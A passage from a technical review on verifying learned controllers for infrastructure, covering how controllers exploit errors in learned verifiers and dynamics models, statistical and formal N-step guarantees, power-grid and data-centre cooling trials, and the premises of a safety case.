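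Some of those violations may be false alarms. The search counts a violation when a trained network's risk estimate exceeds a threshold, and it alters states to make them less familiar, which may produce states the robot cannot reach. But the graph was clearly inaccurate, since it preserved the policy's action in 83 per cent of the clusters on one navigation task, 51 per cent on the other and only 37 per cent for insulin dosing.

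Le and colleagues also prove that the combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or starts in a state marked as high-risk, that the risk network is accurate everywhere, and that the uncertainty estimate flags unfamiliar states with probability at least $1-\delta$. The experiments cast doubt on the first assumption, and none of them measured $\delta$, so no sample data supports the statistical guarantee's bound.

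### Speed, scale and the real plant

Sampling can be thousands of times faster than exact verification. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. Two probabilistic methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, took 0.65 and 0.3 seconds, with errors of 0.02 and 0.06 per cent.

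Despite their small errors, both probabilistic methods covered only about 90 per cent of the unsafe region, and about 76 per cent on two other tasks. An engineer could use such a map to choose where to retrain a policy, but a filter that intervened only inside the mapped region would miss a tenth or more of the unsafe inputs. A third method, PREMAP, took 12.8 seconds on VCAS and covered 91 per cent with no error, so part of the gain in speed came from accepting an incomplete map rather than from sampling. All these methods examine single decisions, and Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem.

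The argument for sampling is stronger for whole trajectories. A test uses only the controller's actions and their results, so a network with a billion parameters needs no more test runs than the small networks that formal closed-loop tools can handle. Lindemann and colleagues add that statistical methods handle random disturbances naturally, whereas a formal method must often treat them all as worst cases.

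The trajectories can also come from the real plant. They then include any sensor errors, delays and faults that occur during the test, even those that a model may leave out or that nobody has thought of.

In tests on the real system, a failed run may be an accident. Engineers can reduce this danger by sampling the model's errors instead of the controller's failures. Suppose they have proved that the tank stays safe for 50 steps if the model's error never exceeds 0.1. To bound the risk per window at 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, they need to show that the error exceeds 0.1 in at most 1 step out of 50,000. This takes about 150,000 independent steps without a larger error. At five minutes per step that is 1.4 years, about as long as testing 2,995 whole windows. The advantage is that a test can fail without an overflow, for example when the error reaches 0.2 while the tank is half full.

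## Controllers optimised against a learned verifier

A verifier's measured error rate applies only to plans generated the same way as the test plans, so it no longer holds once a controller searches for plans that the verifier accepts or is trained to produce them.

Suppose a learned verifier judges plans for filling the tank. One randomly generated plan in 100 is unsafe, and the verifier misses a tenth of those, so each plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe and still passing. An operator who generates one plan and follows it if it passes takes that risk. If a planner generates 1,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one of them is unsafe and passes is

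$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A planner that picks at random among the plans that pass has only about a 0.1 per cent risk of picking an unsafe one. But planners pick the plan with the highest reward, and if the reward is for filling the tank quickly, plans that approach or cross the limit tend to score highest. If an unsafe plan that passes always has the highest reward, the risk is the full 63 per cent. If it is 100 times as likely to be picked as a safe plan, the risk is about 8 per cent. To reduce the risk from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the verifier would have to wrongly pass no more than one plan in a million. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million random plans without a mistake.

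*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) shows that using a verifier to choose among candidate actions should beat choosing one at random whenever the verifier is right more than half the time. The result assumes the verifier is equally accurate for every action, which is false if its mistakes cluster among the actions it ranks highest.

In *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026) used a learned verifier to choose among candidate grasps for a robot picking up a moving bottle. A random grasp succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time. One neural verifier, trained on about 280 labelled grasps, did best with two candidates, and its success rate fell to 43.7 per cent with the full set, below the random rate. A verifier built from decision trees and trained on the same labels reached 59.6 per cent, so the decline is not inevitable. Good grasps were available, since choosing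 among 16 candidates after two trial runs of each gave 85.4 per cent. Hong and colleagues write the expected gain over a random choice among K candidates as $H_K - R_K$, where $H_K$ is the gap between the best candidate and the average one, and $R_K$ is the gap between the best candidate and the one chosen. More candidates help only if $H_K$ grows faster than $R_K$.

### Why the error rate changes

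A controller can raise the verifier's error rate by reaching new states, by querying the verifier many times, or by searching for inputs that the verifier misjudges. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

The verifier can make errors in new states even if the controller never uses it. If the training data come from operators who kept the tank level near 70, and the new controller keeps it near 89, the verifier has little data on the levels it must check. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) found this effect in a simulated layer of fluid heated from below, where good control turns a flow with four circulating cells into one with two. A model trained on random actions couldn't predict the two-cell flow. A model trained on data from the controller as it learned could, but it was less accurate on the initial four-cell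 flow.

Repeated queries raise the risk even when the plans come from the test distribution and the verifier is right on average. Suppose the limit is 90 and the verifier's prediction of a plan's peak level has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 plans that would all peak at 91, the lowest prediction is about 87.8 on average, so the planner finds a plan that seems to have 2 per cent to spare. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several names for this effect, including the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. Predictions for a single plan are also biased if we look only at cases where it passes. By a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the prediction in those cases is too low by 1.53 on average for a plan that peaks at 91.

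Running the verifier again on the same plan removes only the part of the error that varies between calls. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that such calls are not independent. If the verifier passes a particular unsafe plan 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over many calls will pass it almost every time.

Deliberate search can find errors so rare that random testing would probably miss them. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, studied a network that predicts voltages and power flows in a small test grid. Its mean squared error was at most 0.0004 on each of 48,600 training points, but an optimisation program found 87 points where the error averaged 0.7 and reached 5.7. At some of these points, the network predicted a voltage of about 0.96 of nominal, above the lower limit of 0.94, when the true voltage was 0.90. Reinforcement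 learning can find such points without anyone intending it, because training reinforces any action with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, even if those predictions are wrong.

### Predicted and real cost

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that both consistently underestimated it. When a policy exceeds its cost budget, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost, which include actions whose cost the network underestimates. If two actions both cost 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11, the lower of the two estimates averages 9.5.

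Learned dynamics models can have the same bias. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents inside a learned model, then compared predicted with real cost over 14 steps. The model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs. In a video-game battle where the cost was the number of units lost, it predicted 0.73, but the real figure was 1.08. For a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit, its predictions were 35 per cent too low on average, with a range of 4 to 68 per cent across the three runs.

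They also prove that the gap between real cost $J$ and predicted cost $\hat J$ is exactly

$$J - \hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \big),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps, $B_c(t)$ is the error in the cost of step $t$, and $B_V(t)$ is the error in the remaining cost that comes from predicting the wrong next state. Both are averages over the states that the policy really visits, so a new policy can widen the gap although the model hasn't changed. In the battle, $B_c$ was less than 1 per cent of the real cost, which suggests that most of the gap came from wrong next states. The experiment doesn't separate exploitation from ordinary error, because a model that underestimated cost for every policy would give the same result.

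The gap matters when training relies on predicted cost to enforce a limit. Shmueli and Shperberg set a limit of 25 on the robot's cost. When they based the penalty for cost on the model's predictions, the real cost averaged 87, compared with 17 when they based it on measured cost. They did only three runs of each kind, and one of the three that relied on predictions met the limit.

Not every planner exploits its model. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all the planners overestimated their reward by about 2, and one that combined gradient-based optimisation with sampling did so no more than those that only sampled. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual reward on a simulated swinging pendulum, probably because the planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Both results are about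 reward rather than safety violations.

A short horizon does help in theory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is really better. For plants with finitely many states, and policies that can vary continuously, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have equal value, either in the model or in reality. But the mistake may be tiny. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probability of any one-step outcome, and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. If one policy is better by some margin in the model, and the other is better by at least that margin in reality, then the margin is at most about $H^2\delta$, where $H$ is the effective horizon in steps. For $\delta = 0.001$, that is 0.1 out of a possible 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, and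 10 out of a possible 100 at a horizon of 100.

### Pessimism and ensembles

The usual defence against model exploitation is pessimism, which means penalising plans where the model is uncertain. In the tank example, the verifier could add three standard deviations to every predicted peak. Many systems measure uncertainty by how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

Suppose five verifiers each miss a tenth of the unsafe plans, and a plan must pass all five. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe plan passes with probability 1 in 100,000, and the 63 per cent for 1,000 plans falls to 0.01 per cent. If all five make the same mistakes, it stays at 63 per cent. Verifiers trained on the same records fall somewhere in between, and a planner that needs all five to agree will tend to find the plans on which they are all wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)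 gives a similar warning about systems in which one model both predicts the future and scores it, because shared data can make the predictions and the scores fail together.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) restricts the model to regions of low uncertainty, so only its errors there can affect the policy. This works if uncertainty is high wherever the model is wrong. Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states the controller has visited and raise the estimated cost of similar states. This reduced violations considerably in their experiments, but it can't help with a hazard the controller has never encountered.

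Some pessimistic methods have a guarantee that still holds after a policy is selected, because it covers every policy the learner might choose. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* holds simultaneously for all the policies selected during learning, but it bounds only their expected cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines a pessimistic cost estimate with a switch to a known safe policy, and proves that with high probability every episode meets the constraint. Such a proof needs a valid bound on the model's error. Shmueli and Shperberg calculated the safety margin their model would require and found it useless if the error in the predicted next state was above 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. From their data, they could show only that the error for each agent was below about 0.7.

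Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) argue in *RENEW* that pessimism keeps a policy from generalising well because it confines the policy to familiar states. They propose repairing the model instead.

### Fresh data from the new controller

RENEW asks people which of two trajectories imagined by a learned model is physically more plausible, focusing on regions where the model is least certain. In tests on simulated mazes, a program that knew the true dynamics answered in place of people. With 1,600 of these labels, the model's share of correct predictions rose from 84–88 per cent to 94–97 per cent, compared with 90–93 per cent when the questions were chosen at random. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not test whether a policy could still exploit the model in these mazes.

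Another approach is to test the candidates that the verifier scores highest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a learned verifier to choose among computer programs. As the number of candidates grew, the verifier's scores kept rising, but the true quality of its choices peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. Choosing by running the programs gave 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. A second experiment ran the verifier's top 32 programs in each round and retrained the verifier on the results. Over ten rounds, this reduced the drift between its scores and the truth by 26 per cent. Testing the highest-scoring candidates on a real plant may cause accidents that the verifier failed to predict, so engineers would have to test them in a trusted simulator or with a backup controller ready.

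Fresh trajectories can also support a new statistical guarantee if engineers count real outcomes. Training a second model on the fresh data and using it to evaluate the controller is not enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that such evaluations can still report gains that don't exist, even if the model is accurate or well calibrated.

### Margins that adapt

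Conformal prediction can turn fresh data into a safety margin, but the margin then changes what the controller does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. When a new margin changes how a robot moves, pedestrians react differently, and the old calibration data no longer match their behaviour.

The same can happen with the tank if predictions are worse near the limit. Suppose a controller that stays $m$ below the limit needs a margin of $3 - 0.5m$. Calibrating without a margin gives 3. With a margin of 3, the controller stays lower, prediction errors shrink, and the next calibration gives 1.5. But a controller with a margin of 1.5 needs 2.25, so it is less safe than promised until engineers calibrate again. The margins eventually settle at 2, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. If the controller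 needed $3 - m$ instead, the margins would alternate between 3 and 0 forever.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a stable margin of this kind. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such iterative method converges under certain conditions but doesn't guarantee safety after each update. Its own method uses a bound on how much the errors can change when the margin changes. If engineers know that the margin the tank needs changes by at most half of any change in $m$, they can lower $m$ straight from 3 to 2 without an unsafe update. That bound has to come from knowledge of the plant. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the alternative of reweighting the old data is hard in practice when there are many variables.

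Selection can also undermine a conformal guarantee when the controller's situation stays the same. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) add a conformal margin to a learned constraint and use an optimiser to find the best solution that satisfies it. They prove that the solution meets the true constraint with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that passing the learned constraint doesn't change how often the margin covers the true value, either among solutions that meet the true constraint or among those that don't. This is a strong assumption because, as they warn, optimisers systematically exploit small errors in learned constraints. Their solutions reached the target rates in experiments, which is evidence for those problems but not for a controller with years to find an exception.

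### Adversarial tests and formal checks

Engineers can search for inputs that the verifier misjudges before they optimise a controller against it. Parker's results show how much this can add to an ordinary accuracy test, but not how often a real grid would come near one of the 87 points, so an adversarial test gives no failure rate. The test also needs a trusted reference. Parker could compare each prediction with the power-flow equations, but for a learned constraint that nobody can write down, the only reference may be an expert or the plant itself.

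Parker's program searched one neighbourhood at a time and found a valid point in 87 of 118 attempts. The 31 failed attempts don't show that the network is accurate in those neighbourhoods.

A formal check over all inputs closes this gap. If a sound verifier proves that no trajectory from the allowed starting states breaks the constraint in the model, a planner cannot find an unsafe plan in that model however many it tries, so the 63 per cent falls to zero. For the same reason, training a controller against a sound verifier, as Wu and colleagues did, is safe as far as the model is concerned.

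Optimisation can make the model's remaining errors matter more. Suppose a few corrupted records cause the dynamics model to predict that water drains away by itself above level 88. A random plan would seldom depend on this error, but a controller rewarded for a high level will learn to keep the inflow open at 88. The proof will certify that controller from every starting state, because the tank never overflows in the model. An error band around the model would prevent this only if it were wide enough at the levels the new controller tends to reach. Engineers should therefore test the band again on data from that controller, starting with cautious limits.

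The same applies to errors in the constraint, such as the tank's learned limit of 93 when the true limit is 90. The operators' usual plans may never end with a level between 90 and 93, so the error may do no harm for years, but a controller rewarded for a high level will raise the tank's level towards 93.

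## Evidence from power grids and other infrastructure

In the published work, no learned controller for infrastructure has both an N-step proof and a trial in a real facility. The proofs apply to models of systems such as a household's batteries or a grid at a single moment. The live trials, mostly of cooling systems, rely on predictions, limits on what the controller can set, and operators who can switch it off.

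### Line limits and topology control

A transmission line heats up as it carries more power, so every line has a limit. A line's loading is its flow divided by that limit, and a loading above 1 is an overload. Operators can't choose which lines carry the power, because the flows depend on where power enters and leaves the grid and on how the lines are connected. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn until the grid collapses.

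*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. It describes two ways to relieve an overloaded line. Redispatch changes the output of generators, which costs money. Topology control operates switches to change how the grid is connected, which costs almost nothing. In the benchmark, each line, generator and load at a substation can connect to either of two conductors called busbars. If some of these components move to the second busbar, the substation acts as two separate junctions and the power takes different routes.

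A substation with four lines, two generators and one load offers 55 such actions, and some substations in larger grids have more than 65,000 possible configurations. Nobody has a practical method for finding the best topology of a large grid, so operators rely on what has worked before. This makes learned controllers attractive, but the number of possible actions makes them hard to verify. If a verifier can't rule out any of 50 switching actions at each step, it has to follow all of them, which gives 125,000 branches after three steps.

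### N−1 and N steps

Grid operators have a safety rule called N−1, which requires the grid to withstand the failure of any single component. Here, N is the number of components, not the number of steps.

Suppose two identical lines supply a town and share the load equally, and each has a limit of 100 megawatts. If demand stays at 120 megawatts for ten steps, each line carries 60, and the plan passes a ten-step check that assumes no failures. It fails the N−1 test because losing one line would leave the other carrying 120. If demand instead starts at 90 megawatts and rises by 30 at each step, the grid initially passes N−1, since one line could carry all 90. But after four steps demand is 210, each line carries 105, and the plan fails a four-step check with both lines in service.

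An N-step proof covers the N−1 criterion only if its set of disturbances includes every single-component outage. In a grid with 186 lines, the largest size in RL2Grid, a single line failure within an hour could happen in 2,232 ways (186 lines × 12 five-minute steps), not counting generator failures. RL2Grid tests only a sample of these, using a simulated opponent that disconnects lines at random. Marchesini and colleagues say that future benchmarks should test all single failures or use adversaries designed for the controller under test.

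Both rules apply in the minutes after a fault. RL2Grid disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, so a controller has about ten minutes to react. In the first example, the controller would have to take 20 megawatts off the surviving line in that time. Only a check over several steps, starting from the outage, can show whether it would succeed.

### An hour without the grid

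*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) gives an N-step guarantee for a small grid that may lose its outside connection (islanding). The example is a house with a solar panel, two batteries and a connection to the public grid. Every minute, a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons decides how much power to store, release, buy or sell. The batteries must always be able to balance the house's supply and demand for an hour of islanding while staying within their charge limits. This requirement sets the horizon at 60 steps, whereas in most of the proofs described earlier the horizon was limited by how far the verifier could get.

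The method works backwards from the end of the hour. It starts with every charge level the batteries allow, finds the levels one minute earlier from which a permitted action leads to one of these, and repeats this 60 times. Suppose the house will need 3 kilowatts after dark. Each battery must keep at least 0.34 kilowatt-hours, so together they must hold 0.68 at the end. Supplying the house for one minute takes 0.05 kilowatt-hours, or 0.051 with discharging losses. The batteries must therefore hold 0.73 one minute before the end and about 3.74 an hour before.

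A safety layer checks whether each proposed action would keep the batteries within the calculated set. If it wouldn't, the layer substitutes the closest action that would. This never took longer than 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for a decision every minute.

Over 50 simulated days, the batteries' shortfall never exceeded 0.00000006 kilowatt-hours, which Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute to their solver's tolerance. A second network, which was penalized for shortfalls but had no islanding safeguard, fell short by up to 0.67 kilowatt-hours, though its daily costs were about 7 per cent lower than the first network's. When the researchers removed the first network's safeguard after training, it also fell short, by up to 0.40 kilowatt-hours, so the guarantee holds only while the safeguard is in place.

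The proof assumes that the battery equations are correct and that errors in the demand and sunshine forecasts stay within known bounds. The researchers produced their forecasts by adding limited noise to real measurements, so the errors stayed within those bounds by construction, but a real forecast could be off by more. The model also leaves out line losses and the power-flow equations, and a model of a larger grid would need both. The batteries may be at their minimum charge at the end of the hour, so the proof does not guarantee safety in minute 61.

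### Verified bounds for a single moment

Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking any limit. An exact solution is slow to compute, but a neural network can learn to approximate it. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated how badly such networks could break the limits for any demand in a given range. They allowed each load to vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value, on test grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet).

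The researchers' verifier, α,β-CROWN, only checks whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they ran a binary search. If the verifier proved a bound, they tried a smaller one, and if it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger one. The result is the smallest bound the verifier proved.

They tested two designs. A "power" network predicts the generator settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional solver. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple equations then give all the other quantities. They trained each design with and without a penalty on the worst violation that the verifier could not exclude. This table gives the results for the power networks and the limits on generator output, in units of a reference power, commonly 100 megawatts.

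| Buses | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Verified bound, ordinary training | Verified bound, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

The tests found no violations, but the verifier could not rule out large ones. The true worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the verifier's upper bound, which no known input reaches. Some of the bounds are clearly loose. For one ordinarily trained voltage network, the verifier could rule out only voltages that exceed the limit by more than 53 times the nominal value. When the researchers narrowed the range of demand to almost nothing, the bounds fell nearly to zero for the power networks but stayed large for the voltage networks.

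For a generator, a bound above zero may not matter much, because a simple program can cut any excessive setting back to the limit. A program can't do that with line flows and voltages, because they depend on the rest of the grid. On the 57-bus grid, verification showed that no demand in the range leads the voltage network with worst-case training to predict a line overload. On the 793-bus grid, the worst-case voltage violation fell from 53 to 0.35, which is still too large for most uses because grids normally keep voltages within a few per cent of nominal.

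The verifier could not check line flows for the power networks because it can't analyse the conventional solver that calculates them. Tests on the 300-bus grid found overloaded lines with these networks. An operator who read only the proofs about generators would not learn about these overloads.

The voltage networks have a different weakness. Their predictions don't exactly match the demand given as input. On the 793-bus grid, the network with worst-case training matched the active power at individual loads to only about 85 per cent on average, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary network. A verified limit on the predicted state therefore applies to a grid with slightly different loads from those specified.

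Each of these proofs covers a single moment, so none shows that the generators could move from one setting to the next fast enough. Giraud and colleagues leave these ramping limits to future work.

*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the highest probability with which any control strategy could keep a grid's voltages safe over a finite horizon of several steps. The estimate comes from a verifier trained by reinforcement learning, so it is not a proof. Even a high value would show only that some controller could keep the grid safe, and the installed one might not.

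### A month on a simulated grid

In RL2Grid, a controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps. A run ends early if the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts. In the topology tasks, a controller trained with the PPO algorithm kept the smallest grid, with 14 buses, running for 74 per cent of the month on average. This rose to 99 per cent when a simple rule made the controller do nothing unless a line was above 95 per cent of its limit.

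On larger grids, no standard algorithm came close to lasting the full month. With 118 buses, random outages and batteries, PPO alone lasted for 4 per cent of the month. It lasted for 28 per cent, or about eight days, when combined with a hand-written rule that restored the original topology whenever the lines were below the threshold, so most of that time depended on the rule. The runs used at most 48 hours of computing in 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a well-funded team could achieve now.

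The benchmark also has two versions with explicit constraints. One forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into separate parts. The other limits the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections over a run, so a controller can satisfy it and still overload a line. Marchesini and colleagues tried an algorithm that penalises violations to limit their expected total. It failed to control even the 14-bus grid, and its overloads were more severe than those of algorithms trained without constraints. They suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

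### A shield that simulates one forecast

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a shield to a learned grid controller. The controller may disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates one step and, if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit, replaces the action with doing nothing.

The test that matters most began each run with a line outage on a 14-bus grid. A run lasted at most 200 steps, and the figures are averages over 20 runs:

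| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single network with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In the second row, where the same kind of shield guarded a worse controller, the average peak loading reached 14 per cent above the limit and some runs ended early. This contradicts Malik's description of safety in this design as a "runtime invariant" that doesn't depend on the quality of the learned controller.

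That can happen because the shield's design has three limits. It simulates a single forecast, so its check gives no guarantee for other levels of demand or further outages. It simulates only one step ahead, and by the time it detects an overload, the overload may be unavoidable. It also never checks whether doing nothing is safe. After an outage, doing nothing may leave a line overloaded until the line disconnects, so it is not a true backup controller. Malik leaves checks over several steps to future work and mentions overloads that spread with a delay as a reason to develop them.

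The two-level controller did much better, with no collapses in 20 runs, but this only bounds its failure rate in such runs at 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. It also doesn't establish N−1 security, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line. If each run removed one of the grid's 20 lines at random, about a third of the lines would probably never have been removed.

On a grid with 118 buses, the single network without a shield also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 0.88 compared with 0.87 for the full system. Those runs were apparently too easy to show what the shield adds. In all the experiments, the shield's predictions came from the same simulator that represented the grid. Malik acknowledges that operators of a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for that simulator.

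### Plans from language models

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repair a power grid that is already violating its limits. The model receives a description of the grid and its violations, which may be out-of-range voltages, overloaded lines or disconnected buses. It outputs a list of actions, such as opening a switch, adding a battery or reducing a customer's load.

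A second program applies these actions to a copy of the grid and calculates the new voltages and flows with a conventional solver. A validator then checks that the original violations are gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan didn't help, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and requests another plan.

On test grids of up to 69 buses, four of six language models from 2025 solved every scenario, and the two smallest solved 63 and 44 per cent of them. The solver's check doesn't depend on how persuasive a plan is, so repeated attempts are less dangerous than with a learned verifier.

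The check still simulates only one case, with one level of demand and no further outages, so an accepted plan could fail the N−1 criterion or stop working when demand rises ten minutes later. The order of the actions may matter too. The program recalculates the grid after each action, but the published algorithm has no rule that rejects a plan for overloading a line partway through. Adding that rule would be easy, since the results are already available. Zhang and colleagues present the system as exploratory, not ready for use.

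### Live cooling at Google

Learned controllers have rarely been tested on real power systems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real-world examples are mainly in low-risk settings such as energy management in buildings. Grid controllers still learn on simulators, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

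The best documented live case is Google's data centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that had controlled the cooling directly for some months. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose, from the actions that met its safety constraints, the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

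Google surrounded the networks with eight safety mechanisms:

- It discarded actions in which the networks had low confidence.
- It checked each action twice, first against a list of limits from the operators and then in the data centre's own control system.
- It monitored the constraints continuously.
- It switched to a neutral state if the system broke a constraint.
- It made that switch gradually, to avoid sudden changes.
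- It kept the cloud software and the plant in constant communication.
- It kept the old rule-based controller as a backup.
- It let operators override the system at any time.

Operators also confined the system to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. None of these measures proves anything about future temperatures. The neutral state, for example, is used after a violation. That may be good enough for a data centre, where a room warms up over minutes and the old controller can take over, but not for a plant where the first violation would already be an accident.

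Gamble and Gao report energy savings of about 12 per cent at launch and 30 per cent after nine months, compared with historical performance. They say the system operated safely but do not give the number of violations or the hours of operation, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from their account.

### Two trials with a learned look-ahead

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is a more detailed report of a later trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. A learned controller ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated days with Trane's rule-based controller so that both met similar weather, which makes the comparison fairer than one with past years. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less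 at the other.

The controller checked constraints over several steps, but with a learned verifier. At each five-minute step it did the following:

1. It sampled 100,000 actions within the permitted settings.
2. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy use of each action and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained quantities would reach over a fixed horizon.
3. It discarded every action for which a prediction, plus a margin based on the ensemble's disagreement, crossed a limit.
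4. It usually chose the remaining action with the best energy score, and occasionally a less certain one in order to learn more.

Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the settings stayed within their limits, because the controller chose them directly. For limits on future measurements, they found a hard guarantee "impossible". They designed the system to satisfy these limits if its predictions were correct, and adjusted it by hand where necessary. The building's own control system could also change an unsafe command. Small violations were acceptable.

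A learned verifier's rare mistakes matter most when a controller chooses the best of 100,000 actions. The networks also learned from what happened after each recorded action, while an earlier controller was making the later decisions. A new controller may make different decisions after the first step, and the prediction for the whole horizon is then wrong even if the prediction for the first step is right. Daily retraining on new data would reduce this error but not bound it.

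The Trane trials used a core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was. The survey describes the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Whether the data-centre system used reinforcement learning matters little for verification, because its predictions came from neural networks either way.

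*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a controller that learned from recorded data and then ran in a production data centre. Google had earlier claimed a 40 per cent reduction from a system that only made recommendations, but the paper notes that critics faulted this claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that corrects unsafe actions after the controller has chosen them. This method had far fewer temperature violations than one that only penalised violations during training.

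Yokogawa's agents also ran on real equipment at the Fadhili gas plant, as did the learned controller in the three-day trial on an industrial energy system. None of these cases involves a waterworks, a railway or a nuclear power station.

### The missing stages

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in supercomputers, proposes moving a controller from simulation to a live plant in stages. After training in simulation, the controller would run with real hardware in the loop. It would then enter "shadow mode" in a working data centre, where it would read live sensors and calculate actions that the data centre would record but not carry out. Gradual use in production would come last. The benchmark itself belongs to the simulation stage.

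Shadow mode is safe and could supply useful data on the dynamics model's errors. But it can't show what the learned controller would do over N steps, because the old controller still determines every state the plant visits. If the learned controller would have let the temperature climb for an hour, the records will show only the first action it would have taken from each state, and the old controller had kept those states safe. Engineers would need a dynamics model to predict what would have happened after each first action.

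Formal N-step guarantees for learned infrastructure control exist only for models of the infrastructure. The household proof covers 60 steps of battery operation, and the optimal-power-flow proofs cover larger grids but only at a single moment. Nath and colleagues drove a real robot along routes covered by a 100-step proof, but we know of no comparable hardware trial of a pump, chiller or grid controller.

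No learned controller on live infrastructure is publicly known to operate under a formal N-step guarantee, though the search behind this finding was narrow. A query of the preprint server arXiv for work since June 2025 on live grids with a safety guarantee returned only Malik's paper, which is a simulation study. Companies may have unpublished proofs, and an operator who is offered such a controller could reasonably ask for a proof.

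## The safety argument for critical infrastructure

An operator with an N-step proof for a learned controller still has to decide whether to run the plant with that controller. Engineers justify such a decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument needs seven premises besides the proof to conclude that the plant is safe to operate.

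| Premise | Evidence for it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The constraints exclude every dangerous state | Hazard analysis, accident and near-miss records, review by a second team | The proof can certify an accident |
| 2. The model allows everything the plant can do | Known physics, error bands that hold on fresh data from the new controller | The plant can follow a trajectory that the proof never covered |
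| 3. The verifier is sound, and the program it checked is the one running | A small separate proof checker, bounds on rounding errors, a checksum of the network's weights | The verdict may be wrong, or may describe another controller |
| 4. Safety continues after step N | An invariant set within reach of every plan | The plant can arrive at step N with no safe action left |
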